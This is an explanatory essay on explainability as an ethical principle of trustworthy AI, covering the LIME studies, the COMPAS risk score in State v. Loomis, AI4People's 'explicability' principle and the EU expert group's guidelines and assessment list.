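# Explainability as an ethical principle of trustworthy AI

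## What explainability means and why it became an ethical question

Explainability is the ability of an AI system, or of the people who run it, to give others understandable reasons for the system's results and workings. It became an ethical demand as courts, banks, hospitals and prisons began sorting people with software that those people could not examine. From 2018 on, European and international bodies included it in their principles for *trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group defined as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. These principles also include much older ones, such as fairness and the prevention of harm. One influential version lists explainability as a fifth principle, called "explicability".

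### Written rules and learned models

Suppose a bank decides on loans using written rules, one of which says that repayments may not exceed two fifths of an applicant's income. An applicant the bank turns down can ask which rule she broke. She can also ask why the limit is two fifths rather than half, because someone at the bank chose it and presumably had a reason.

To build a machine learning model for loan decisions, a bank's engineers collect the records of past borrowers, choose a general form of model, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. In the simplest case, the model multiplies income by one number, debts by another, and so on, then adds the results, and the bank refuses applicants whose total is too low. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current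 AI, sums feed into further sums and the parameters can run into the billions. Nobody at the bank chose these parameters individually. An engineer can print them all out and report how often the model is right, but still be unable to tell an applicant why the line between approval and refusal is where it is.

In training, a model also learns whatever patterns help it predict, sensible or not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that sorted newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity and was right on 94 percent of the messages held back for testing. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which came from the message header and appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3 percent, close to chance. A second version,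 trained after removing many of these accidental clues, scored lower on the held-back messages (88.6 percent) but higher on the web pages (69 percent). Anyone choosing between them by the usual test score would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

There is more to learn about a model than its accuracy, but several things can stand in the way. One is secrecy, when a company or agency knows how its system works and declines to tell. Another is lack of expertise, since a reader without statistics may not understand a method even when it is public. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that specialists may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram that links variables by probabilities), while laypeople are more comfortable with a few weighted factors. A third is complexity that even experts can't follow. Even a plain weighted sum becomes incomprehensible when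 thousands of factors contribute to it, although every weight is visible, and a large neural network is far harder to understand.

People call a system a *black box* when its workings are secret or too complex to follow. These problems need largely different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, but it can't make a complex system understandable. That requires either building a simpler model that people can follow directly or using a separate method to produce an explanation after the fact (a *post-hoc* explanation). A post-hoc explanation may lack *fidelity*, the term researchers use for how well it matches what the model actually does.

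### Four words that are easy to confuse

*Interpretability* is how far a person can understand a model directly, without a separate explanation. A weighted sum with five terms is highly interpretable. *Explainability* is broader because it also covers models that nobody can read directly, provided that someone can still give good reasons for their results. *Transparency* is broader still and means openness about the whole system, including its data, documentation, purpose, limits and explanations. *Accountability* means that somebody has to answer for what the system does and put right what goes wrong. They need information to do this, which is why *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that accountability presupposes transparency.

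In practice, a system can have some of these properties and lack others. A bank could be transparent by publishing every parameter of its neural network and all the training data, yet no applicant would learn why she was refused. Another bank could give each applicant a clear reason and disclose nothing else about its system. A transparent system may also be inaccurate or unfair, as NIST concedes, but these faults are harder to detect in an opaque one.

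Official documents define explainability and interpretability differently, so readers have to check the definitions in each one. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and reported that the people who write AI standards have no agreed definition of either term. Its own working definitions are close to the ones above: explainability is an ability to communicate, and interpretability is a human ability to understand. NIST instead uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how", and interpretability for "why", along with what the result means to the user. A provider can therefore improve a system's interpretability, in NIST's sense, by attaching a description of why it made a recommendation. Many machine-learning researchers would say that a system needs such a description because it is not interpretable.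 NIST is revising its framework and may change the wording.

### A husky in the snow

In a second experiment, the best-known demonstration of what an explanation can reveal, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad program. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on only twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty more photographs, the program answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

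The researchers then showed ten of the program's answers to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the program called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students said they would trust the program in the real world, and twelve mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the researchers' own method, which greys out patches of a picture and records how the output changes. Afterwards, three students trusted the program and 25 mentioned snow.

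The study is small, as its authors admit, and the students answered the same questions twice with no comparison group that simply took a second look. *LIMEtree* (2020) later reexamined the husky photograph and found that LIME's explanation changes with the colour used to cover the patches. A patch of snow replaced with its own average colour becomes off-white and still looks like snow, so the model's output may barely change. This casts doubt on the importance of snow in the published explanation. It doesn't cast doubt on the flaw in the deliberately bad program, because Ribeiro and colleagues had seen its habit in the sixty photographs without LIME. But it does show that an explanation can be persuasive and still depend on an arbitrary setting.

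The case raises an ethical concern because the ten students were ready to trust the program, even though they knew the field and had seen two mistakes that pointed to its fault. Mislabeling a dog does little harm, but a program with the same fault could be used to assess chest scans or job applications.

### The defendant and the trade secret

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a risk tool Northpointe had designed for corrections departments. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview, and displays the risk of reoffending as three bars on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three, and the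 judge cited the assessment as one reason for refusing probation.

Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it calculated the scores or weighted each factor. Loomis argued on appeal that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of information used in sentencing him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court acknowledged that he could not challenge the calculation, but said he could read the 21 questions and answers in the report (one answer listed twelve earlier arrests), correct any mistakes, and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

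The difference between the inputs and the method matters for a defendant who wants to challenge his score. If he can see only his answers, he can show that he had eleven arrests rather than twelve, but not that the formula gives arrests too much weight or compares him with the wrong people. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing court did not know which state's population the comparison came from.

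The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as decisive on whether an offender can live safely under supervision. It also required each report to carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy. Loomis's case is weak evidence that a hidden score changes sentences, since the trial judge said afterwards that his would have been the same without it. The case is stronger evidence that the courts knew little about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers.

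COMPAS often serves as the standard example of an inscrutable machine-learning model, and it is a poor one. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that it grew out of years of sociological work and is not a modern machine-learning model at all. It takes in 137 items from a questionnaire and condenses them into a few subscales. Northpointe's documentation gives the raw score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, which in slightly tidied notation is:

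violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Court staff could work with a formula like that if they had the weights and the method for calculating each subscale, but the developer withheld these for business reasons.

The secrecy of Northpointe's formula also had consequences outside the courtroom. Journalists at ProPublica had concluded from Florida data that Black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Their calculation assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line. When Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the formula from the same county's records, they found a curve instead. They estimated that the raw violence score drops by 0.205 a year up to about age 22 and by only 0.025 a year after 48. If they are right, Northpointe's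 documentation is wrong and ProPublica's inference about race fails. But their reconstruction may be wrong, because they had none of the questionnaire items on work, education or drug use. Only Northpointe could confirm their guess, and publishing the formula would have settled the question.

Rudin and colleagues conclude that fair procedure requires giving people a clear and checkable account of life-changing decisions, whichever definition of a fair outcome one prefers. They accept that trade secrets generally give companies a reason to develop prediction tools, but deny that this justifies secrecy in predicting reoffending. Simple formulas based on age and past crimes have predicted it as well as black-box models on several data sets, and academics will produce such formulas for free.

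Prison authorities are still adopting tools of this kind. Michigan planned to begin a trial of a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The system comes from Recidiviz, a nonprofit whose corrections platform uses AI. A prisoner's classification affects how freely he can move and which courses he can take. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, and that they did not explain in their announcement how they arrived at the figure. This is a lack of transparency in the wide sense, which even a perfect explanation of one prisoner's security level would not remedy.

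### Who asks for an explanation

Loomis, his judge, Northpointe's programmers and a state inspector might all ask why COMPAS rated him a high risk, but they would want different things from the answer. Loomis is the *decision subject*, the person the system helps make a decision about. He wants grounds to contest the score or, failing that, to learn what he could do to change it. The weights would have helped him, as would a plain statement of which answers raised his score.

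The judge is a professional user who has to decide how far to rely on this particular score. Doctors face the same kind of decision. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The explanation is useful to a doctor because she can compare it with what she knows about flu and the patient. A decision subject often lacks the knowledge to make such a comparison.

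Developers want to find and fix faults, and a list of the words a program relied on can help them do that, though it would be no use to a defendant or a judge. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of the newsgroup program to online workers with no training in machine learning and asked them to remove words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes of work for each final program, the retrained programs did much better on the web pages.

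A regulator or auditor is less interested in any single result. Nannini and colleagues describe the auditor's purpose as judging whether a model is ready for use. That requires evidence of how the model behaves over many cases and on the population it is used on. Nobody had yet completed such a study of COMPAS in Wisconsin. Standards bodies now divide the audience further. A technical specification on explainability from ISO/IEC (2025) sets out separate objectives for ten kinds of stakeholder, including users, developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects".

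Lawmakers, philosophers and engineers disagree on three questions about explainability. The first is whether it is a principle in its own right, level with fairness and the prevention of harm, or a part of transparency that matters because it serves those principles. The second is whether requiring it is justified by a person's claim, like Loomis's, to examine what others hold against him, or by the better chance of catching a program that relies on an irrelevant cue, such as snow in the background of a photo. The third is what kinds of explanation there are, since one that helps a developer may be useless to a defendant.

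## The AI4People proposal of 2018: explicability as a fifth principle

The best-known argument for making explainability a separate principle came from AI4People, a forum launched in February 2018 by Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy. The forum brought together EU institutions, companies, civil society groups and the media to agree on the foundations of a "good AI society". The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its scientific committee of twelve experts, most of them academics. The committee's report, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), adopted four principles from medical ethics and argued that AI needs a fifth, which it called *explicability*.

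### Four principles from medicine

In the mid-1970s Tom Beauchamp and James Childress were teaching moral theory to doctors, nurses, scientists and journalists at Georgetown University. Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and Childress towards a theory of duties that can bind even when breaking them would produce better results. They noticed that both theories supported much the same principles, so a hospital could use the principles without first deciding which theory was right. Their book *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, set out four principles.

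*Beneficence* is the duty to do good, which includes preventing harm and weighing an action's benefits against its risks. *Non-maleficence* is the duty not to inflict harm. *Justice* concerns who gets what, for example which patients receive a scarce new treatment. Respect for *autonomy* means leaving people free to make their own decisions. It also requires doctors to disclose information and make sure that the patient understands it, according to the summary in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*. In medicine, the duty to explain is therefore already part of one of the four principles.

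Deciding what counts as a separate principle takes some judgement. While working on the book, Beauchamp was also drafting the Belmont Report for a US commission on research with human subjects. That report treats "do no harm" as part of beneficence, while the book separates them. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts that Beauchamp and Childress thought the duty not to injure people was distinct from the duty to help them, and stricter.

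Each of the four principles is binding *prima facie*, so it holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it in a particular case, and none ranks above the others in advance. For instance, health officials may quarantine someone with a dangerous infection even though this restricts the person's liberty. Beauchamp and Childress apply these principles through *specification* and *balancing*. Specification turns a principle into a narrower rule, such as requiring surgeons to obtain written consent. Balancing settles a conflict in a particular case. *Compassionate Principlism* repeats their example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but finds that a patient needs her. She considers how urgent the outing is and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, she stays.

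If explicability is a principle of this kind, other considerations can override it too. A bank might owe an applicant an explanation and still be right to withhold the part that would reveal another customer's data.

### Sorting 47 principles

By 2018 so many organisations had published ethical principles for AI that the number of lists had become a problem. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, a later version of the proposal, Floridi and Cowls (2019) worry about a "market for principles" in which companies and governments choose the set they like best. AI4People therefore compared existing lists instead of starting afresh. The committee looked for recent documents from reputable bodies with at least national scope, and excluded any that covered a single industry.

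AI4People selected six documents on AI ethics. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in January 2017, and the Montreal Declaration followed a forum that November. The IEEE, an association of engineers, published the second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement in March 2018, and a committee of the UK House of Lords proposed an AI code in April. The sixth was the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

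The committee counted 47 principles in these documents after excluding some. Asilomar has 23, but the committee left out five that concern the conduct of research. It used only three of the Partnership's eight tenets because the rest deal largely with the organisation's own aims.

Most of the 47 principles fit easily under the headings from medical ethics. The Lords committee's call for AI to serve "the common good" is a form of beneficence. Privacy, a principle in five of the six lists, went under non-maleficence, as did Asilomar's warning about an AI arms race. Montreal's aim of eliminating discrimination went under justice. Autonomy changed the most. Patients usually lose it when illness leaves them unable to decide, whereas people who use AI hand over decisions willingly. Floridi and colleagues describe autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back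 later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

What remained was a group of demands to understand AI systems and to hold someone to account for them. The documents use different words for these demands:

| Document | Words placed under explicability |
|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | "transparency" |
| IEEE | "transparency" and "accountability" |
| European Group on Ethics | "accountability" in the 2018 paper, "transparency" in the 2019 version |
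| House of Lords committee | "intelligibility" |
| Partnership on AI | "understandable and interpretable" |
| Montreal Declaration | none quoted |

Floridi and colleagues treat all of this as one principle with two parts. *Intelligibility* answers the question "how does it work?", and *accountability* answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" They call the first a matter of knowledge and the second a matter of ethics.

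The wording in the documents varies more than a single heading suggests. Asilomar's "transparency" consists of two principles, one about finding out why an AI system caused harm and one about explaining judicial decisions. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called them "much too narrow" soon after they appeared. A loan applicant rejected by a bank for a sound but undisclosed reason would struggle to invoke either. According to UK Parliament's summary of its report, the Lords committee put "intelligibility and fairness" in the same principle, so AI4People had to divide it between explicability and justice. Floridi and his co-authors also took a different word from the European Group's statement in 2019 than they had in 2018, although the statement had not changed.

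### Patient or doctor?

Floridi and colleagues justify adding a principle mainly by analogy with medicine. In a hospital it is usually clear who gives treatment and who receives it, and the four principles set out what the doctor owes the patient. They ask whether, with AI, "we" are the patient, the doctor who prescribes the treatment, or both. They answer that it depends on who "we" are, because a small fraction of humanity develops the technology and almost everyone else lives with the results. The people affected therefore need to understand what others are doing to them and know who is answerable for it, and these two needs correspond to the two parts of explicability.

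The roles can overlap within a single decision. To a loan applicant, the bank's loan officer is the doctor, since she acts on the model's recommendation. But she did not build the model and cannot see how it works, so to the company that supplied it she is closer to a patient. When something goes wrong, the applicant may not know whether to complain about the officer, the bank or the supplier.

The analogy is less convincing as proof that AI raises a new problem, because medicine is unequal too. A few people design drugs and everyone else takes them, often without knowing how they work. The claim of novelty depends more on the paper's observation that often only leading experts can see or understand how an AI system works, and perhaps not even they can. The doubt about experts is well founded for the largest neural networks.

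### How explicability is supposed to enable the other principles

Floridi and colleagues also argue that explicability makes it possible to apply the other four principles, because people cannot apply them to a system they know nothing about. People need to know different things for different principles, and much of this knowledge has nothing to do with how a model works internally.

The paper says that for AI to be beneficent, people must be able to understand what good it is actually doing, and in which ways. Suppose a hospital installs a program that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital can learn about the program's effects by comparing deaths on wards that use it with deaths on wards that don't, even if nobody can look inside the program.

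The paper makes the same argument about harm, but here timing matters. Comparing wards reveals harm only after patients have suffered it. If engineers discover that the program relies mainly on whether a doctor has ordered a certain blood test, they can predict before anyone is hurt that it will fail in a hospital where doctors order the test routinely. Knowing how a program works helps predict such failures but is not always necessary, because careful testing in new conditions can reveal some of them. The flaw in the newsgroup program, which relied on a word in message headers, also showed when researchers tried it on ordinary web pages.

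Autonomy requires people to know how the AI "would act instead of us", so that they can make an informed choice about who should decide. A pilot has to know what the autopilot will do when a sensor ices over, and how quickly she would have to take control. A manual and simulator training can teach her this without explaining how the software works. In a situation that nobody has tested, she would need to know more about the mechanism, because there is no past behaviour to go by.

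The argument about justice depends most on understanding a system's inner workings. The paper says that someone must answer for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of why it arose. For example, if a bank's model refuses nearly everyone from one district, the supplier may have trained it on skewed records, the bank may have set the approval threshold too high, or a clerk may have entered the district's data wrongly. The applicants see the same refusals in each case, so someone has to trace how the system reached its results to find out who is at fault.

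This covers only part of what the paper means by justice, which also includes ending discrimination and sharing the benefits of AI. An auditor can detect unequal refusal rates by counting refusals in each group. Responsibility also doesn't have to depend on fault. The forum's white paper, *AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, 2019), suggests in a footnote starting from the Roman legal formula that whoever gains from a situation must also bear its inconveniences. Under that rule, the bank would compensate the applicants because it profits from the model, whatever happened inside the model.

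Somebody could therefore accept the enabling argument and still think that regular testing, published outcome figures and strict liability would satisfy most of it. We need a further argument to show that an individual is owed the reasons for her own result, such as Loomis's claim in Wisconsin that a person has a right to examine what others hold against her.

### What agreement among six documents can show

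The overlap is decent evidence that expert bodies shared a concern in 2017 and 2018, but much weaker evidence that the concern amounts to a basic moral principle. Beauchamp and Childress defend their four principles by appeal to what they call the common morality, defined as the "universal norms shared by all persons committed to morality" (quoted in *Toward a Global Bioethics*). They contrast it with "particular moralities", which include professional practice and institutional guides. AI4People's six documents are institutional guides, so even perfect agreement among them would not put explicability on the same footing as the duty not to injure, unless one could also show that explicability follows from something more widely shared. The medical principles are also disputed, and in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) were still replying to critics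 who deny that a common morality exists.

People can also agree on a principle's wording but disagree about what it requires. In 2020 Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told a House of Lords committee that about 100 ethical codes and guidelines had appeared since the Lords began their inquiry in 2017. She said there was general consensus on the principles, but that many of them change with the cultural context and "have no one universal meaning". A bank and its customers could both endorse transparency but disagree about whether the bank should publish its formula.

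The choice of template also affected the result. The committee sorted the documents by the four medical principles, and the demands that did not fit became the fifth. In medicine, however, respect for autonomy already includes disclosing information and checking that the patient has understood it. Once AI4People described autonomy as control over delegation, the demand for understanding no longer had an obvious place among the four. The documents alone therefore could not have settled the number of principles, though this does not make the fifth a mistake. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which supports the fifth principle, acknowledges that interpreters of the medical approach disagree about how many principles there are and how to derive them.

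### One name for two demands

There is a good practical reason to join intelligibility and accountability. Even with a full explanation of an unfair refusal, an applicant has no way to challenge it if nobody is obliged to reconsider it. An official who accepts responsibility may apologise and pay compensation, but the same error may happen again if the official can't find out what caused it.

The drawback of a single label is that it makes it easy to claim credit for meeting only half of the principle. A supplier could publish charts of the factors its model relies on, describe the product as explicable, and disclaim all liability in the contract. The label also makes failures harder to diagnose. Loomis knew which judge had sentenced him and which company had produced his score, but not how the company had calculated it. In other cases the method may be public while every organisation involved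 blames another. A legislator who learned only that both systems lacked explicability would not know whether to require disclosure or to assign liability, which need different laws. It seems better to keep the shared name for general statements of principle and to assess the two halves separately.

### Explanations for individuals and for courts

Floridi and colleagues follow the principles with twenty recommendations, mainly for European policymakers. They call explicability "a critical tool" for building public trust in AI. That aim is riskier than the enabling argument suggests, because an explanation can lead people to trust a system they shouldn't.

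Recommendation 4 proposes a framework for explaining systems that make "socially significant decisions". Individuals should be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially when something has gone wrong. The committee expected each industry to need its own version, and wanted professional associations to help write it with experts in science, business, law and ethics. The wording leaves open whether people must be told the reasons for their own result. A bank could explain its decision-making process by describing in general how its model scores applicants, without telling one applicant what counted against her.

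Recommendation 5 calls for legal procedures and better IT systems in the courts so that judges and parties can scrutinise algorithmic decisions. One of its examples is the disclosure of sensitive commercial information in intellectual property cases. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for instance to national security, the committee suggests technical substitutes such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic methods that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could use one to prove that it had applied the same secret formula to a defendant as to everybody else. That would rule out some kinds of tampering, but it would not show that the formula was any good, which was what Loomis wanted to contest.

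A separate recommendation covers redress for people harmed by AI. The possibilities include an "AI ombudsperson" to investigate allegedly unfair uses, a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance for some products. The committee expected these to depend on the explanations from recommendation 4. For example, a person who doesn't know why a bank turned her down can hardly say in a complaint what it should correct.

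### The 2019 version

In 2019, Floridi and Cowls kept the five principles and most of the reasoning. They specified that intelligibility is for non-experts, such as patients and business customers, as well as for experts such as engineers. They also tightened the argument about justice. In 2018, accountability for a negative outcome required "some understanding" of its causes, while in 2019 the outcome had to be "serious" and the understanding "adequate".

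Floridi and Cowls are also more cautious about the agreement among the six documents. They say the framework would benefit from the views of other regions, China in particular, because all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. In their table of results, the IEEE document contains only three of the five principles, and the Partnership's tenets contain four.

The same table adds three newer documents, all of which contain all five principles: the AI4People paper itself, the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, and a recommendation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They can't serve as independent confirmation because, by Floridi and Cowls's own account, the expert group had "largely adopted" the framework and had in turn influenced the OECD. Their paper also discloses that Floridi had chaired AI4People and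 was a member of the expert group.

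## The EU expert group's guidelines, 2018 to 2020: from principle to checklist

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked its 52 members, including Floridi, for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group wrote about explicability in a draft for public comment (December 2018), in its final guidelines (April 2019) and in a list of self-assessment questions for organisations (July 2020). Over that period, it changed its view of why people need explanations and which people organisations should explain decisions to.

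### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted all five AI4People principles and credited the project with proposing and justifying them. The experts meant to show how organisations could put existing principles into practice, not to write "yet another list of core values".

The expert group divided explicability into two kinds of transparency under the slogan "Operate transparently". *Technological transparency* means that people with different levels of expertise can understand an AI system, and that auditors can examine the algorithm and the supply chain of its data. *Business model transparency* means that people know what the developers and operators intend to do with the system. A careers app could have the first without the second if it accurately explained why it recommended a course to a user, but the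 company behind it concealed that it makes money by selling her answers to recruiters.

Accountability is half of the principle in AI4People's version, but the experts give it one short sentence, which mentions "accountability measures" without describing them. They also say that individuals and groups may request evidence of the "baseline parameters and instructions" behind a decision from the developer, the organisation using the system or another company in the supply chain. A rejected job applicant, for example, could ask what criteria an employer had set for its software. But the experts do not say which of these parties would have to answer her.

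Apart from trust, the draft's main justification for explicability is an argument from medical ethics about informed consent. The High-Level Expert Group on AI derives the principle of autonomy from the right to human dignity, and informed consent from autonomy, which it puts into practice. People can't give informed consent to something they don't understand, so explicability is a precondition for it.

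Consent fits a job application less well. An applicant who refuses to let software score her CV will usually have to look for work elsewhere, so her agreement doesn't mean much. Consent also comes before the decision and requires a general description of how the employer selects people, but her most pressing questions arise after she has been turned down.

In a passage on identifying people with AI, the experts themselves observed that consumers give consent "without consideration". Loi (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, found this hard to reconcile with their use of informed consent as a basic value. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, and a group of Swiss researchers issued this response to the draft, with Michele Loi, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, as its main author. If people click "I agree" without thinking, a better explanation on the same screen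 will not make their consent much more meaningful.

### The 2019 guidelines: rights, principles and requirements

The group received more than 500 comments on the draft and presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, 2019). The guidelines were voluntary, but EU lawmakers later drew on them for the AI Act.

In the guidelines, the ethical part of trustworthy AI begins with fundamental rights from the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The experts sort these into five families: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality, and citizens' rights. From the rights they derive four principles, which are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The principles in turn lead to seven requirements, which are specific enough for a company to act on. For an employer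 that uses AI to screen job applicants, they would mean roughly this:

| Requirement | What the employer should ensure |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Recruiters can overrule the system and do not rely on it too heavily |
| Technical robustness and safety | The scores are accurate, and there is a fallback if the system fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Applicants' data are safe and of good quality |
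| Transparency | Staff can trace, explain and openly describe what the system does |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system does not put, say, disabled applicants at a disadvantage |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The effects on work, society and the environment are acceptable |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and applicants can obtain redress |

The guidelines keep explicability, the newer principle, but drop beneficence, one of the four principles from medical ethics. Much of beneficence's content reappears in the requirement of societal and environmental well-being. The group links that requirement to fairness and the prevention of harm in its later self-assessment list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020). The group may have dropped beneficence partly because the guidelines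 start from rights, which generally require companies to avoid harm more than to do good.

The experts also changed their justification for explicability. They still called it crucial for users' trust, but they dropped consent and argued instead that people can't properly contest a decision without information about it. They linked the principle to Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy and a fair trial. They also made it a condition of fairness, because to challenge a decision and obtain redress, a person has to be able to find out who is accountable for it and how it was made.

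This better suits decisions that people can't realistically refuse, and it requires a different explanation. To contest a rejection, the applicant needs to know which facts about her counted, whether the employer had them right and who has the power to reconsider. Loomis made much the same argument about his risk score in Wisconsin.

### How the principle became a requirement

Transparency, one of the seven requirements, covers most of the principle of explicability. The experts divided this requirement into traceability, explainability and communication.

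*Traceability* means keeping records of the data, how people collected and labelled them, the algorithms and the system's decisions. *Explainability* means being able to explain both the technical process and the human choices around it. When a system significantly affects someone's life, that person should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their expertise. The organisation should also be able to explain why it uses the system and how much the results influence its decisions, a requirement that now covers business model transparency. *Communication* means telling people that they are dealing with AI and what it can and cannot do, including how accurate it is.

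Suppose an engineer with fifteen years' experience gets a low score from an employer's software. The employer's records might show that the software misread the dates on her CV and credited her with only five years. An explanation of the score might show that experience counted most, so the mistake is probably why she didn't get an interview. If the supplier had also warned recruiters that the software has trouble with unusual page layouts, one of them might have checked her CV by hand. Without any one of the records, the explanation or the warning, the employer would have found it harder to discover or correct the error.

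The guidelines make accountability, including audits and redress, a separate requirement from transparency, whereas AI4People's principle combined the two. An employer that gives excellent explanations but has no complaints procedure would therefore do well on transparency and badly on accountability.

The experts admitted that explainability can conflict with accuracy. An employer, for example, might have to choose between a short list of weighted factors, which is easy to explain, and a neural network that predicts job performance slightly better but is harder to explain. The guidelines ask organisations to reason about such trade-offs and document them, but contain no formula for deciding how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. They also ask organisations to abandon a system in its current form if they can't find an ethically acceptable trade-off.

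How often explainability and accuracy conflict is a factual question, and the experts were right to say only that they might. Rudin and colleagues' examples from criminal justice show that they do not have to. An employer that defends an opaque model as more accurate should therefore be able to show that it tried a simple model and got worse predictions.

### When nobody can explain the result

The experts also conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular result or which combination of inputs contributed to it. They call these cases black boxes, a term they do not apply to systems that are merely secret. As substitutes for an explanation, they suggest traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. These measures "may be required", provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The High-Level Expert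 Group on AI repeated this clause almost unchanged in 2020.

The substitutes can help a rejected applicant. The employer's records may show that the software scored somebody else's CV under her name. An auditor may discover that the software rejects women more often than men with the same qualifications. A manager who sees the published error rates may look at her application again. But if the software read the right CV and the audit found nothing wrong, she will still not know why she got a low score.

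The condition about fundamental rights could make the clause strict or lenient. The guidelines tie explicability to the right to an effective remedy. If applicants can't exercise that right without knowing the reasons for a decision, a system that can't supply those reasons fails the condition, even with the substitutes in place. If audits and records are enough for a remedy, most black-box systems could pass. The experts did not settle this question, although the answer determines whether an employer may use an unexplainable model.

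Whether an explanation is possible also depends on the choice of model. The employer in the example bought a black box, and with a simpler model it might have been able to give the applicant her answer. In the trial version of the assessment list, attached to the 2019 guidelines, the group asked developers whether they had looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job. The final list of 2020 does not include that question, so a developer can now answer every question about explainability without saying why it chose an opaque model.

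The clause at least does not excuse a company like Northpointe, which could have explained Loomis's score but declined to. The High-Level Expert Group on AI adds, however, that auditability need not mean making intellectual property public. A company could meet the auditability requirement by letting an independent auditor inspect its formula in confidence, but this would give a defendant no basis for challenging a score in court.

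### More explanation where errors do more harm

Under the guidelines, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences would be if its output were wrong. The 2019 text contrasts shopping recommendations with a system that assesses whether a convicted offender should get parole. The draft contrasted recommending songs with recommending a critical medical treatment.

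This is sensible, since explanations take time and money and few people want a written account of why an app played them a song. But the test considers only the consequences of *wrong* results, and people can need explanations of correct ones too. Suppose an applicant is turned down for a job because she lacks a licence that the work requires. The system made no error, but if she knew the reason, she could get the licence.

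In 2020 the group added a few words to the test, which now concerns the consequences of inaccurate output "to human life". This could mean people's lives in general, which would include losing a job, or only matters of life and death, which would hardly include hiring. The first reading is more likely, because the experts mention people's livelihoods and rights throughout, but an employer who wanted to do less could choose the second.

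### Two questions for an employer

The Commission trialled the assessment list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. It gathered feedback through questionnaires, written comments and fifty in-depth interviews with selected organisations. The final version, ALTAI, came out on 17 July 2020. The trial list had three questions on explainability, with seven sub-questions, while ALTAI has two. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" and the other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions.

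The ALTAI glossary distinguishes a *user*, who uses, supports or maintains the product, from a *subject*, whom the system affects. In hiring, the recruiter is a user and the applicant is a subject.

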